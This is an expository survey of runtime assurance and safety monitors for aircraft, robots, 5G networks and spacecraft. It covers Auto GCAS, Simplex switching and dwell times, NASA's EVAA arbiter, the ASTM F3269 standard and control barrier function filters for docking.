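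Needless pull-ups can also cause accidents. Suppose pilots make a million low passes, one of which would end in a crash without the system. If the system intervenes wrongly on one pass in 1,000, it causes about 1,000 needless pull-ups while preventing that one crash. If one in 500 of those pull-ups led to a collision with another aircraft, the system would cause two accidents for every crash it prevented.

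To find a trigger that pilots would accept, Burns's team had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots generally did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to intervene when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then, a pilot in control would normally have pulled up. But such a late recovery leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

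This order of priorities guided the design, but authority in flight follows a different order. Once the trigger condition is met, the autopilot overrides a pilot who has not responded. The requirements make this happen as rarely and as late as possible.

### The record so far

The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without relating them to hours flown. His corrected figures helped revive the programme.

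Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. That is a strong result, but even if the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560 pull-ups, at 95 percent confidence.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count as 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Tal Galaor, the head of the company's Israeli division, gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Air Force had forecast that the system would save ten lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's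 remaining service life, so both counts of pilots saved already exceed the forecast for lives.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In two cases in 2020, the pilots regained consciousness during the automatic pull-up and helped complete it. Popular Science reported that the Air Force Safety Center still credited the system with saving their lives. This seems fair, since the pull-up had begun before either pilot could act.

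A witness may be unable to tell which controller acted. Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles up to below 4,400 feet. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, shouted "Two recover" over the radio and then saw the jet roll upright and climb. He did not know whether the student or the system had recovered the jet until he watched the recording from the student's cockpit display.

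A switch between controllers is a distinct event, so it is much easier to record than the cancelled forces in Brooks's robot. But a log of switches would not include cases where the pilot pulled up a fraction of a second before the system would have acted. To find them, engineers would also have to record how close the recovery path came to the terrain.

### Crashes it did not prevent

In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea lost part of its electrical power while in cloud, 11 seconds after takeoff. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot's instruments then showed a false horizon without indicating a failure. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover, and ejected safely at 710 feet. Auto GCAS could not help because it had also failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

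Auto GCAS is designed for this kind of disorientation, but the same electrical fault that misled the pilot also removed the protection. A proof that the backup controller works doesn't cover this case unless it also covers the power supply and sensors the backup depends on.

Crenshaw dealt with a milder version of the sensor problem in a laboratory where software drove small cars using positions from a camera. The cars sometimes collided because the camera software got their positions wrong. Crenshaw used a Simplex design to improve the position estimates and made the software report its confidence in them, so that a car could stop when its location was uncertain. An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, but a similar report would at least have warned the pilot that the horizon display was unreliable.

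Other losses fall outside the system's coverage. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes into the sea and the ground in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing it. Auto GCAS also does not detect other aircraft, although midair collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its pull-up could cause such a collision. The laboratory has tested a system that covers both ground and midair collisions, which must handle several monitors at once, the problem that NASA's EVAA software addresses. When the laboratory described this work, the combined system still lacked a data link suitable for everyday use.

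The US Navy and Marine Corps developed a similar system for older Hornet fighters after seeing the F-16 rescues, Naval Aviation News (2026) reports. The Navy will also begin fitting Auto GCAS to newer Super Hornets and to Growlers, the Super Hornet's electronic-warfare version, according to Aviation Week.

### Handing control back

Auto GCAS can return control as soon as the aircraft is climbing safely, because a conscious pilot is unlikely to dive at the same hill again. Faulty software, however, may repeat its mistake. If the backup returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the advanced controller can immediately recreate the danger, and the two controllers start to alternate rapidly. This switching, which engineers call chattering, makes movement jerky and can wear out motors and brakes.

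Suppose a backup controller takes over whenever a vehicle exceeds 10 m/s and hands back control at 10 m/s or below. The advanced controller always accelerates at 2 m/s², the backup always brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the speed every 0.1 seconds. The speed goes from 10.2 to 9.7, 9.9, 10.1, 9.6, 9.8, 10.0 and back to 10.2 m/s, so the module switches controllers four times in 0.7 seconds.

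One remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it. If the backup keeps braking until the speed is below 8 m/s, control switches only about once every 0.9 seconds. Another is a minimum dwell time, a period after a switch during which no other switch can happen. A half-second dwell time for the backup would have much the same effect, but a two-second one would brake the vehicle almost to a standstill each time.

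A Simplex system can safely require the backup controller to keep control for a minimum period, called a dwell time, though this reduces performance somewhat. The system must never guarantee the advanced controller a minimum period, because the decision module may need to replace that controller at the next check.

### Acting on old readings

The right dwell time depends partly on how long an action takes to show up in the arbiter's measurements. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang studied this in *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), using a 5G mobile network with simulated radio signals. Two software agents shared control of the network's capacity, which comes in units called resource blocks. One agent gave a protected group of users two more blocks whenever their data took longer than 18 milliseconds to arrive. The other saved energy by removing two of the available blocks whenever less than 72 percent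 of them were in use.

Each agent acted every 5 seconds, but an action took about 7 seconds to appear in the measurements. Suppose the protected group needs two more blocks. The first agent adds them. Five seconds later, its measurements don't yet show the change, so it adds two more. The energy agent eventually detects unused capacity and cuts the total. This slows the data down again, and the first agent requests more.

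Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's first result states that, under certain conditions, the system never settles and keeps swinging by at least

δ × ⌈τ/*T*⌉

where δ is the size of one step, τ the delay, *T* the time between actions, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here this gives 2 × 2 = 4 blocks. The main condition is that the agents amplify each other's changes, so that a small change by one comes back as a larger one after the other has responded.

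The remedy is an arbiter that rejects a change to any setting that has changed in the last 8 seconds. Because 8 seconds is longer than the delay, the readings used for each accepted change already reflect the previous change to that setting. The arbiter also rejects changes that would commit more capacity than exists, and ranks the agents' requests by priority. A second result is that the accepted changes must then stop at a workable setting.

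The paper only sketches both proofs, and the second sketch has a gap. The 8-second rule applies to each setting separately, so one agent can still change the group's share using readings taken before the other agent changed the total. The sketch gives no reason why this would be harmless.

In the experiments, after an initial settling period, the arbiter reduced the average swing in total capacity from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. It also almost eliminated shortages for a second group of users, who had fallen below their minimum data rate 40 percent of the time. But the protected group's delays exceeded the limit 93 percent of the time, up from 85 percent.

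These results provide little evidence about the dwell time itself, because only 11 of the 548 changes that the arbiter rejected came too soon after another change. The other 537 failed the capacity check. The evidence for endless swings is also limited. When demand rose a second time without the arbiter, total capacity moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted minimum of four.

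The explanation of overshooting still makes sense and also applies to Simplex. If a decision module hands control back based on readings taken before the backup took over, it isn't responding to anything the backup has done.

### Replacing the proof with a check

Simplex requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and for many machines they don't know how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The backup controller can be a neural network, and it can be wrong, because it proposes complete escape plans that the decision module checks while the machine is running.

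At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The backup controller then proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. For example, a car could pull over and stop, or a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

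Take the vehicle from the braking example, now 12 metres from the wall:

1. The advanced controller proposes accelerating. The backup's plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. This needs 11.41 metres, so the decision module accepts the plan and the vehicle accelerates.
2. The wall is now 10.99 metres away and the speed is 10.2 m/s. The advanced controller proposes accelerating again, but the new plan would need 11.85 metres, so the module rejects it.
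3. The module continues with the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. The vehicle stops about 0.6 metres from the wall.

If the backup controller had crashed at step 2 or proposed something absurd, the result would have been the same. The proof works by induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one. If a check takes too long, the module stops it and uses the stored plan.

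A decision module that rejected every proposal would be safe if the vehicle started out parked, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a second property, which they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a way out, the backup always finds one when it exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

In a simulated test of the design, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Without checks on the networks, two aircraft collided. With the checks, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart. Their paths formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

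The design still depends on the decision module working correctly and on its model of the machine being accurate. If the simulation were run with good brakes when the road was wet, the decision module would accept the same bad plan that the original Simplex design relied on. Control can return to the advanced controller as early as the next step, once that controller proposes a command that has a safe plan. This keeps interruptions short, but the safety proof does not rule out rapid switching between the two controllers.

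### Several backups for one robot

The larger the recoverable region, the more freedom the advanced controller has. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this region by using more than one backup controller. They built a wheeled robot for tasks such as delivering parcels in a city, and required it to stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

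One backup drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. Before the robot is in use, a program works out the situations from which each backup can return it to the path. During operation, the decision module predicts where the advanced controller's command will lead and allows the command if at least one backup could recover from there.

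Once a backup has taken over, the module may switch to a faster backup but not to a slower one during the same recovery, so the two backups cannot alternate. In Jäger and colleagues' system, the advanced controller regains control when the robot enters a small region around the path where their stability analysis allows switching. They do not use a fixed dwell time for this handback either. They added hysteresis as a further precaution, but it made no consistent difference in simulation.

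In a simulation that matched the model used for the calculations, the robot never went more than 1 metre from its path. With both backups available, the advanced controller kept control until the robot was 0.44 metres off the path on average, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one backup or the other. Having both backups therefore gave the advanced controller slightly more freedom.

The physical robot was much harder to keep on its path. Jäger and colleagues introduced steering faults while it drove in circles, and varied how far ahead the decision module looked. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in the matching simulation, but on the real robot it led to violations with every choice of backup, and the robot once strayed more than 11 metres.

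Looking ten steps ahead prevented violations when the robot had a single backup controller. With both backups, the robot still broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when the module had switched directly to the faster backup. Every combination kept the robot within 0.7 metres only when the lookahead was 15 steps. Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to movement that their model left out, and suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to it. Until the model covers that movement, the lookahead length has to be found by trial and error on the real robot rather than derived from the proof.

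## NASA's EVAA: choosing between several safety monitors

Jäger and colleagues' two backup controllers both had the job of bringing the robot back to its path, but an aircraft faces several kinds of hazard, and escaping one can lead into another. A pull-up that clears a hillside may take the aircraft into other traffic or closed airspace. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center calls this a "force fight", in which one system steers away from an aeroplane towards rocks and another, avoiding the rocks, steers back towards the aeroplane.

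Skoog had worked on Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. His team at NASA then developed the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a software framework that can override either a human pilot or an autonomous mission program. Its arbiter is called Moral Compass.

### A separate monitor for each hazard

Each monitor in EVAA covers one kind of hazard. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog show seven safety functions, including ground collision, air collision, obstacles, airspace boundaries and forced landing. A monitor that detects danger sends the Moral Compass a type of manoeuvre and a number, called the consequence, for how bad the outcome would be if the monitor did not get control. The Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest number. A command coupler then translates the manoeuvre into settings for the aircraft's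 existing autopilot.

The monitors all calculate their consequences from the same rules of behaviour. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, these rules put human safety first, then avoiding damage to property, then completing the mission. An unpiloted aircraft may therefore have to destroy itself to avoid a piloted one.

Skoog argues against a single large monitor that weighs all the hazards together, because it would become as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to supervise. He compares separate monitors to a pilot's scan, in which the pilot checks the ground, then the traffic, and so on. Engineers can also test a small monitor against a single hazard and add another without rewriting the rest. Skoog told Aviation Week that his team could probably have weather avoidance running in simulation within four weeks.

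The argument is convincing for the individual monitors, but some of the complexity moves into how they interact. Seven functions form 21 pairs, any of which might conflict, and testing each monitor alone doesn't cover those conflicts. By 2021 the monitors for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace also shared collision-avoidance code. This leaves less code to verify, but a mistake in it could disable several protections at once.

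### An engine failure near a boundary

In a hypothetical case, an unpiloted aircraft is carrying medical supplies along the edge of a no-fly zone when its engine stops. It is above a crowded park, and the nearest empty field within gliding range is inside the zone. The rules assign 200 to a collision with a piloted aircraft, 100 to a crash among people, 10 to the loss of the aircraft, 5 to entering this no-fly zone and 1 to abandoning the delivery.

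1. A health check detects the engine failure. The aircraft can glide but no longer climb, so the monitors have fewer manoeuvres to choose from.
2. The forced landing monitor predicts a crash in the park. It requests a right turn towards the field and reports a consequence of 100.
3. The boundary monitor predicts that the aircraft will enter the no-fly zone. It requests a left turn and reports 5. The mission software still has a route to the destination, with a consequence of 1.
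4. The Moral Compass selects the forced landing monitor. The coupler sends the autopilot a new heading, and the aircraft crosses the boundary.
5. A light aeroplane appears ahead. The air collision monitor reports 200 and takes control for a few seconds. Once the aeroplane has passed, the forced landing monitor again has the highest number.

If the no-fly zone protected helicopters landing at a hospital, the rules might assign 150 to entering it. With the same software, the boundary monitor would then win at step 4, and the aircraft would come down in the park.

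### Bad data and emergencies

All these predictions depend on accurate measurements. If the altimeter is stuck at too high a reading, the forced landing monitor may choose a field that the aircraft cannot reach. EVAA's integrity manager checks for such faults. One of its methods is dynamic consistency checking, which compares independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. An aircraft gliding through still air must lose height, so a constant altimeter reading would reveal a fault even if the altimeter reported no error.

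The integrity manager also checks the monitors' output. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists cross-checks of boundaries, checks on how long a monitor persists, and checks on the mission's progress. Brooks's robot lacked a progress check when it stood in front of a wall with an unreachable goal behind it.

A conventional runtime assurance system has one switch, but EVAA adds a second for degraded operation. Hook and Skoog explain that the ordinary safety monitors should keep working in an emergency, and that engineers can't be equally certain of the results from those monitors and from emergency systems. In their diagram, the forced landing system supplies guidance, as the mission software does, while the collision monitors request manoeuvres. This suggests that one switch can replace the mission's route with an emergency route, while the other lets a collision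 monitor interrupt either route. The ground monitor would still need some way to permit the landing itself.

### What NASA tested

EVAA's first flight tests, which began in May 2017 on a small unpiloted aircraft, examined how the monitors would interact with no integration between them. In a staged conflict involving a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, control passed between the waypoint-following software, the boundary monitor and the ground collision monitor. Skoog lists this among the project's accomplishments but doesn't report how many runs or failures there were, so the test shows that such handovers can work but not how reliably.

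The second phase was to use the HQ-90, an unpiloted aircraft of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically. NASA planned four stages:

- EVAA would first only read the sensors.
- An operator would then trigger its avoidance manoeuvres by hand, to measure how much space each one needed.
- The ground and air collision monitors would start to act on their own.
- The team would add forced landing, boundaries, route replanning and health checks.

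The pandemic prevented these flights. The team instead connected the real EVAA hardware to a flight simulator, at first in team members' homes.

In a later account of the simulator tests, NASA reports that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small unpiloted aircraft. Its forced landing system matched or exceeded the safety of human pilots who had the aircraft in sight. The landing result covers rural and wilderness areas, where a glider has plenty of empty ground, so the invented park would be a harder test.

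Neither result measures arbitration directly. According to the abstract of *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), a report on the project, EVAA resolved priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and handled highly complex situations safely, in a way that "could exceed human capabilities". The abstract gives no figures for this, so it is fairly weak evidence.

### The manoeuvre that nobody requests

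Responding only to the worst hazard can mean missing a manoeuvre that deals reasonably well with two. For example, a light aircraft might be flying towards rising ground, with traffic above and to the right. The table shows the consequence that would remain after each manoeuvre, again with invented numbers.

| Manoeuvre | Ground | Traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 100 | 90 |
| Climb straight ahead | 0 | 90 |
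| Turn left without climbing | 60 | 0 |
| Climb to the left | 5 | 5 |

The ground monitor requests a straight climb and reports 100. The air monitor requests a level left turn and reports 90. The Moral Compass selects the climb, which leaves the traffic hazard as bad as before. The climbing left turn is much better overall, but neither monitor ranks it first, so the Moral Compass never receives it. Arbi-Q, the learned arbiter for a simulated rabbit, had the same limitation.

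EVAA can switch to the air monitor as soon as the ground hazard has gone, which helps if there is still time for a second manoeuvre. But collision avoidance systems are designed to wait until the last moment so that pilots will accept them, and this delay may leave too little time for a second manoeuvre. For example, if each manoeuvre takes two seconds and both have to begin within one second, the second starts at least a second too late.

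Each monitor could also send the arbiter a list of which manoeuvres would work and which would not, and the arbiter could then look for one acceptable to both. NASA describes a display on which the ground monitor shows that the aircraft cannot clear the terrain to the right or straight ahead, but can clear it by turning left. Skoog's diagram for the second phase includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that NASA considered something similar. Hook and Skoog's diagram shows only a manoeuvre type and a consequence for the collision monitors.

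A newer system has flown a manoeuvre much like the one in the table. Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which works with the defence company Shield AI on a multi-monitor system for the company's Hivemind mission software. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) reports that in a November 2025 flight, traffic on the right and terrain hemmed in the test aircraft, which escaped with a climbing left turn. Logan doesn't explain how the system selected this manoeuvre, so the flight is not evidence that a highest-consequence rule would select it.

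### Fighters: one monitor that takes account of another

The US Air Force took a different approach with the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which combines Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft. The aircraft-avoidance system predicts flight paths 4.5 seconds ahead and coordinates escape manoeuvres with the other aircraft over a data link. Ground avoidance has priority, according to Ed Griffin, Lockheed Martin's programme manager, in an Aviation Week article reproduced in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *AW vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016). But he said the aircraft-avoidance system is also "terrain aware", so it never commands a manoeuvre that would force the ground system to intervene.

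In the hardest test, two F-16s flew head-on towards a gap between two mountains in California. They were 1,200 feet apart in height, but the software treated them as level with each other. Both aircraft banked right and made a 5-g climbing turn. One passed between a peak and the other aircraft, according to another Aviation Week article, reproduced in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *ACAS for jagerfly* (2017). Auto GCAS alone would have rolled the wings level and pulled up, regardless of what was in the way.

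For two hazards this is probably better than the Moral Compass, because the air system rejects manoeuvres that lead into terrain before choosing one. But it is harder to extend, because each new monitor would have to account for every hazard ranked above its own. The monitors also become less independent, since an error in the terrain map can now cause errors in the air system too.

A fixed order of hazards also has to suit the aircraft. If every maneuver that avoids the other aircraft leads into the ground, Griffin's rule excludes them all. That would be wrong for an unpiloted aircraft on course to hit a piloted one. Skoog's slides class a ground collision as loss of property and an air collision as loss of life, so EVAA would prioritize avoiding the other aircraft over avoiding the ground.

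### Who decides what counts as worse

EVAA's shared rules avoid some of the trouble with separately trained Q-values because all the monitors use the same scale. Skoog stresses that the architecture does not set the weights, which should come from a regulator or whoever has authority over the area. The rules can also change with location. In the Aviation Week interview, Graham Warwick gives the example of an aircraft loading local privacy and noise rules as it enters the airspace over Tulsa. Authorities on either side of a city limit would need to use compatible numbers, or crossing it could accidentally change how hazards are ranked.

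Even the order of life, vehicle and mission doesn't settle how to treat small risks. Under a strict ranking, an aircraft would have to destroy itself to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. The alternative is to multiply each harm by its probability. If a death counts as 100 times as bad as the loss of the aircraft, the aircraft would save itself whenever the chance of killing someone was below 1 percent. Many people would find that threshold far too high. NASA's descriptions could fit either approach, since they mention both a fixed order of priorities and "weighing the odds of safety".

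Even a well-chosen scale depends on the accuracy of the monitors' estimates. If the forced landing monitor's map shows an empty field where a festival is being held, the monitor will report a low consequence for landing there.

### What the aviation standard requires

NASA's work influenced a standard from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for industry. The first edition of F3269, on runtime assurance for unpiloted aircraft, appeared in 2017. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were part of the group that revised it, credit EVAA in their paper *ASTM F3269* with prompting discussions about modular functions, recertification after software changes and arbitration between monitors. The project's ideas helped shape the second edition's requirements for systems with several monitors and several recovery functions, the standard's term for backup controllers.

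The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* is the second, published in 2021. It requires a system with more than one monitor to have an arbitrator that evaluates each monitor's recommendation and selects a recovery function. Exactly one source may control the output at any time. Designers must also have a priority scheme for choosing between recovery functions. Choosing the lowest-risk outcome is only one possible scheme under the standard, so both the Moral Compass and a simple fixed ranking would qualify.

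The standard covers several runtime assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to control the same output. So if a company buys ground and air collision avoidance systems from different suppliers and both command the autopilot, it cannot claim that each complies on its own. It has to place them under a common arbitrator.

The standard also limits where an aircraft may rely on such a system. Designers work out the set of conditions *D*ᴍ in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and the set *D*ʀ in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is the overlap:

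*D*ᴍ ∩ *D*ʀ

This formula can be misapplied when there are several hazards. Suppose that in some valley the ground monitor works but a pull-up is impossible, while the recovery function for traffic works. The valley belongs in the overlap only if the traffic recovery function also keeps the aircraft clear of the ground. Designers who test each recovery function only against its own hazard would wrongly count the valley as covered. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more carefully by requiring a monitor that can trigger a "suitable" recovery function. They also call for more research on arbitration between monitors.

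Conflicts in EVAA should be fairly easy to record, because every monitor reports a manoeuvre and a number. Hook and Skoog's design for the ground collision monitor already includes recording. In *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022), Samoy, Carrillo and Mikaelian set out to build displays of the manoeuvres available to the ground and air monitors, so that an operator could see when the two had few options in common. The ASTM standard has nine requirements for the safety monitor, but none obliges designers to keep the recommendations that the arbitrator rejected.

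## Spacecraft docking: filtering actions through constraints

EVAA's arbiter gives one monitor full control of the aircraft until the hazard has passed. A safety filter interferes less. It leaves the task module's proposed action unchanged if the action satisfies stated constraints, and otherwise changes it as little as possible to satisfy them.

Filtering actions through constraints suits spacecraft docking because the spacecraft must approach a target without hitting it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the DART spacecraft tried to rendezvous with a satellite without human help in 2005 and collided with it after a series of faults. A backup controller that retreated whenever the target was close would prevent such collisions, but it would also prevent docking.

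### How the filter chooses an action

Engineers describe the safe set, the states in which they want to keep the machine, with a function *h*. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For a vehicle at position *x* driving towards a wall at position 10, *h* can be the remaining distance, 10 − *x*. If the task module proposes the action *u*ₚ, the filter solves this problem at every control step:

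choose the *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖²

subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The first line picks the action closest to the proposal. In the second, d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes under action *u*, and α is a positive number that the designer sets. If every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the condition, *h* is a control barrier function.

On the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero, so the condition allows only actions that keep *h* from falling. Inside the set, *h* may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks along with *h*. Even if *h* always falls as fast as allowed, it follows *h*₀e^(−α*t*), where *h*₀ is its starting value, and so approaches zero without reaching it.

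In the wall example, if the action is simply a speed, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ α(10 − *x*)

Suppose the task module keeps proposing 3 m/s. With α = 1, the filter allows this speed until the vehicle is 3 metres from the wall, then slows the vehicle gradually. With α = 0.5, the slowing starts at 6 metres. A larger α gives the task module more freedom but leaves more of the braking until the vehicle is close to the wall.

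A spacecraft can't choose its speed directly, because its thrusters only change the speed gradually. This makes the choice of *h* harder. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the constraint, but no action can save it. The safe set has to leave out such states. For a craft at distance *d* that approaches at speed *v* and can slow down at rate *b*, a suitable function is

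*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

This is the distance to the target minus the stopping distance, which also determined when the backup controller had to brake in the Simplex example.

### Explicit and implicit safe sets

A formula like this defines an explicit safe set. Engineers work out the formula beforehand, so the filter only has to insert the current distance and speed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that methods for finding such formulas scale badly to complicated machines, and that the resulting set is often much smaller than it needs to be.

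An implicit safe set has no formula for its boundary, so the filter simulates a backup trajectory, as in the Black-Box Simplex design. The current state is safe if that trajectory breaks no constraint and ends somewhere the craft can stay indefinitely. For a craft near another satellite, the trajectory can end on an elliptical path around it, twice as long as it is wide, which the craft can follow without using fuel.

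Instead of switching controllers, a filter can use the simulation to calculate how a change in the command would alter the backup trajectory, then constrain the command accordingly. Implicit sets are easier to adapt when the machine or its surroundings change, but they require more computation in flight, and prediction errors grow with the length of the trajectory.

Engineers can also train a neural network to represent *h*, but verifying that the network really is a barrier function takes a lot of computation over a large set of states. A grid with ten points per dimension has a million points in six dimensions, whereas a single path needs only about ten. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the function during operation, and only for the region the machine could reach in the near future. If the check fails,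 their monitor gives a warning early enough for a fail-safe to act. They tested this on a simulated satellite rendezvous and report that it added little computation. The drawback is that engineers learn about a flaw in the function during the mission instead of before it.

### Four filters for one docking task

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tests four designs on a simulated docking in three dimensions. The constraints lowered the craft's speed limit as it approached the target, so that a fault nearby would do less damage. If the limit were 0.2 m/s plus 0.002 m/s per metre of distance, for example, the craft could fly at 2.2 m/s from a kilometre away but only 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

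Each of the four designs pairs one of the two kinds of safe set with one of two kinds of intervention. One kind of intervention is the hard switch used in Simplex.

| | Explicit safe set | Implicit safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Checks the state against a formula and hands over to a backup controller near the edge | Simulates the backup trajectory and hands over before it would break a constraint |
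| Optimization | Uses the formula to adjust the command | Uses the simulated trajectory to adjust the command |

All four filters kept the craft within its limits, so the choice between them depends on computing needs and interference. Optimization generally needs more computing than switching, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues. Dunlap and colleagues discuss interference but give no numbers for it. Switching can make the commands chatter, while optimization changes them smoothly.

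The comparison does not include fuel use, which is a significant gap for a satellite that cannot refuel. Smoother commands might well save fuel, but a filter that makes many small corrections could also use more fuel than one that rarely acts.

### More constraints at once

Later work has mostly added constraints. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues describe the US Air Force's STARS programme, which developed filters for neural networks that steer one satellite around another to inspect it. They report 14 constraints but list only 11. The inspecting satellite must not collide, even if its thrusters fail, and must not point its sensors at the Sun. It must also keep its battery charged, its parts at an acceptable temperature and its antenna in contact with the ground. Some constraints, such as a limit on total fuel use, don't fit the barrier form, so STARS adds a switching mechanism for them.

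Most of the filter configurations took well under 2 milliseconds per step on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, so computing time need not be an obstacle, even on the modest processors that spacecraft carry.

Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, deal with a harder target, a tumbling satellite that a spacecraft has to catch with a robotic arm. Different companies often build the parts of such a spacecraft, so they gave each part its own controller and its own filter. The filters run in a chain:

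1. The first adjusts the thrust so that the craft stays inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and outside a minimum distance. The corridor extends 5 degrees to each side, or about 0.9 metres at a distance of 10 metres.
2. The second takes this thrust as given and adjusts the turning force, so that the craft keeps facing the point it has to grasp.
3. The third takes both as given and adjusts the forces in the arm's joints.

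In 100 simulated runs, with the target rotating as fast as once every 42 seconds, the craft always stayed within its approach and pointing limits. The three filters together took 1.59 milliseconds on average and 3.75 at most, out of 100 milliseconds available. In the main simulation, the controllers broke the limits without the filters.

The chain works in only one direction. When the arm moves, it pushes back on the craft, and the first two filters don't account for this. The effect was small in the simulations, but Meinert and colleagues don't prove that it always will be, or that the later filters can always find an acceptable action after the earlier ones have run.

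*Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies barrier constraints to a learned controller for close approaches, both during training and in operation. It also demonstrates the controller on real hardware.

Several of the STARS constraints concern the direction the craft points, so they can easily conflict. McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) tested a filter for such constraints in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* and found that it enforced all of them at almost all test points.

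### A wall ahead and a truck behind

A filter can reject every action even when all the constraints are reasonable. For example, a vehicle stands at *x* = 9.8, facing a wall at 10, while a truck at 9.6 approaches from behind at 1 m/s. The vehicle can't steer, its action is its speed *u*, and α = 1.

- **Wall:** *h* is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2, and it changes at the rate −*u*. The condition is −*u* ≥ −0.2, so the speed must be at most 0.2 m/s.
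- **Truck:** *h* is 9.8 − 9.6 = 0.2, and it changes at the rate *u* − 1. The condition is *u* − 1 ≥ −0.2, so the speed must be at least 0.8 m/s.

Each constraint is easy to meet alone, but no speed meets both. Testing the wall constraint on an empty road and the truck constraint in an open field would not reveal the conflict.

Changing α helps only briefly. In general, the speed must be at most α(10 − *x*) and at least 1 − α(*x* − *y*), where *y* is the truck's position. Both are possible only if

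α(10 − *y*) ≥ 1

The vehicle's own position cancels out. With α = 1, the conflict begins when the truck is 1 metre from the wall. With α = 2.5, it begins at 0.4 metres, the truck's current distance, and the only permitted speed is 0.5 m/s. If the truck keeps going, it reaches the wall in 0.4 seconds and crushes the vehicle whatever the filter does.

But the set of actions can be empty even when a crash is avoidable. If the truck is about to stop at 9.7, the vehicle would be safe standing still. The conditions with α = 1 rule this out because they include the truck's current speed but not its braking.

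When no action satisfies the constraints, the optimization returns an error instead of a command. The surrounding program then determines what the vehicle does. It might repeat the last command, send a zero command or let the unfiltered proposal through. A programmer may have chosen this default without thinking of it as a safety decision. Unless the program logs the error, the conflict stays hidden.

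### Ranking the constraints

One remedy is to satisfy the constraints in order of importance. If the wall constraint ranks first, the vehicle moves at 0.2 m/s, the permitted speed that comes closest to satisfying the truck constraint. If the truck constraint ranks first, the vehicle moves at 0.8 m/s. The prototype STARS interface lets operators rank the constraints by dragging them.

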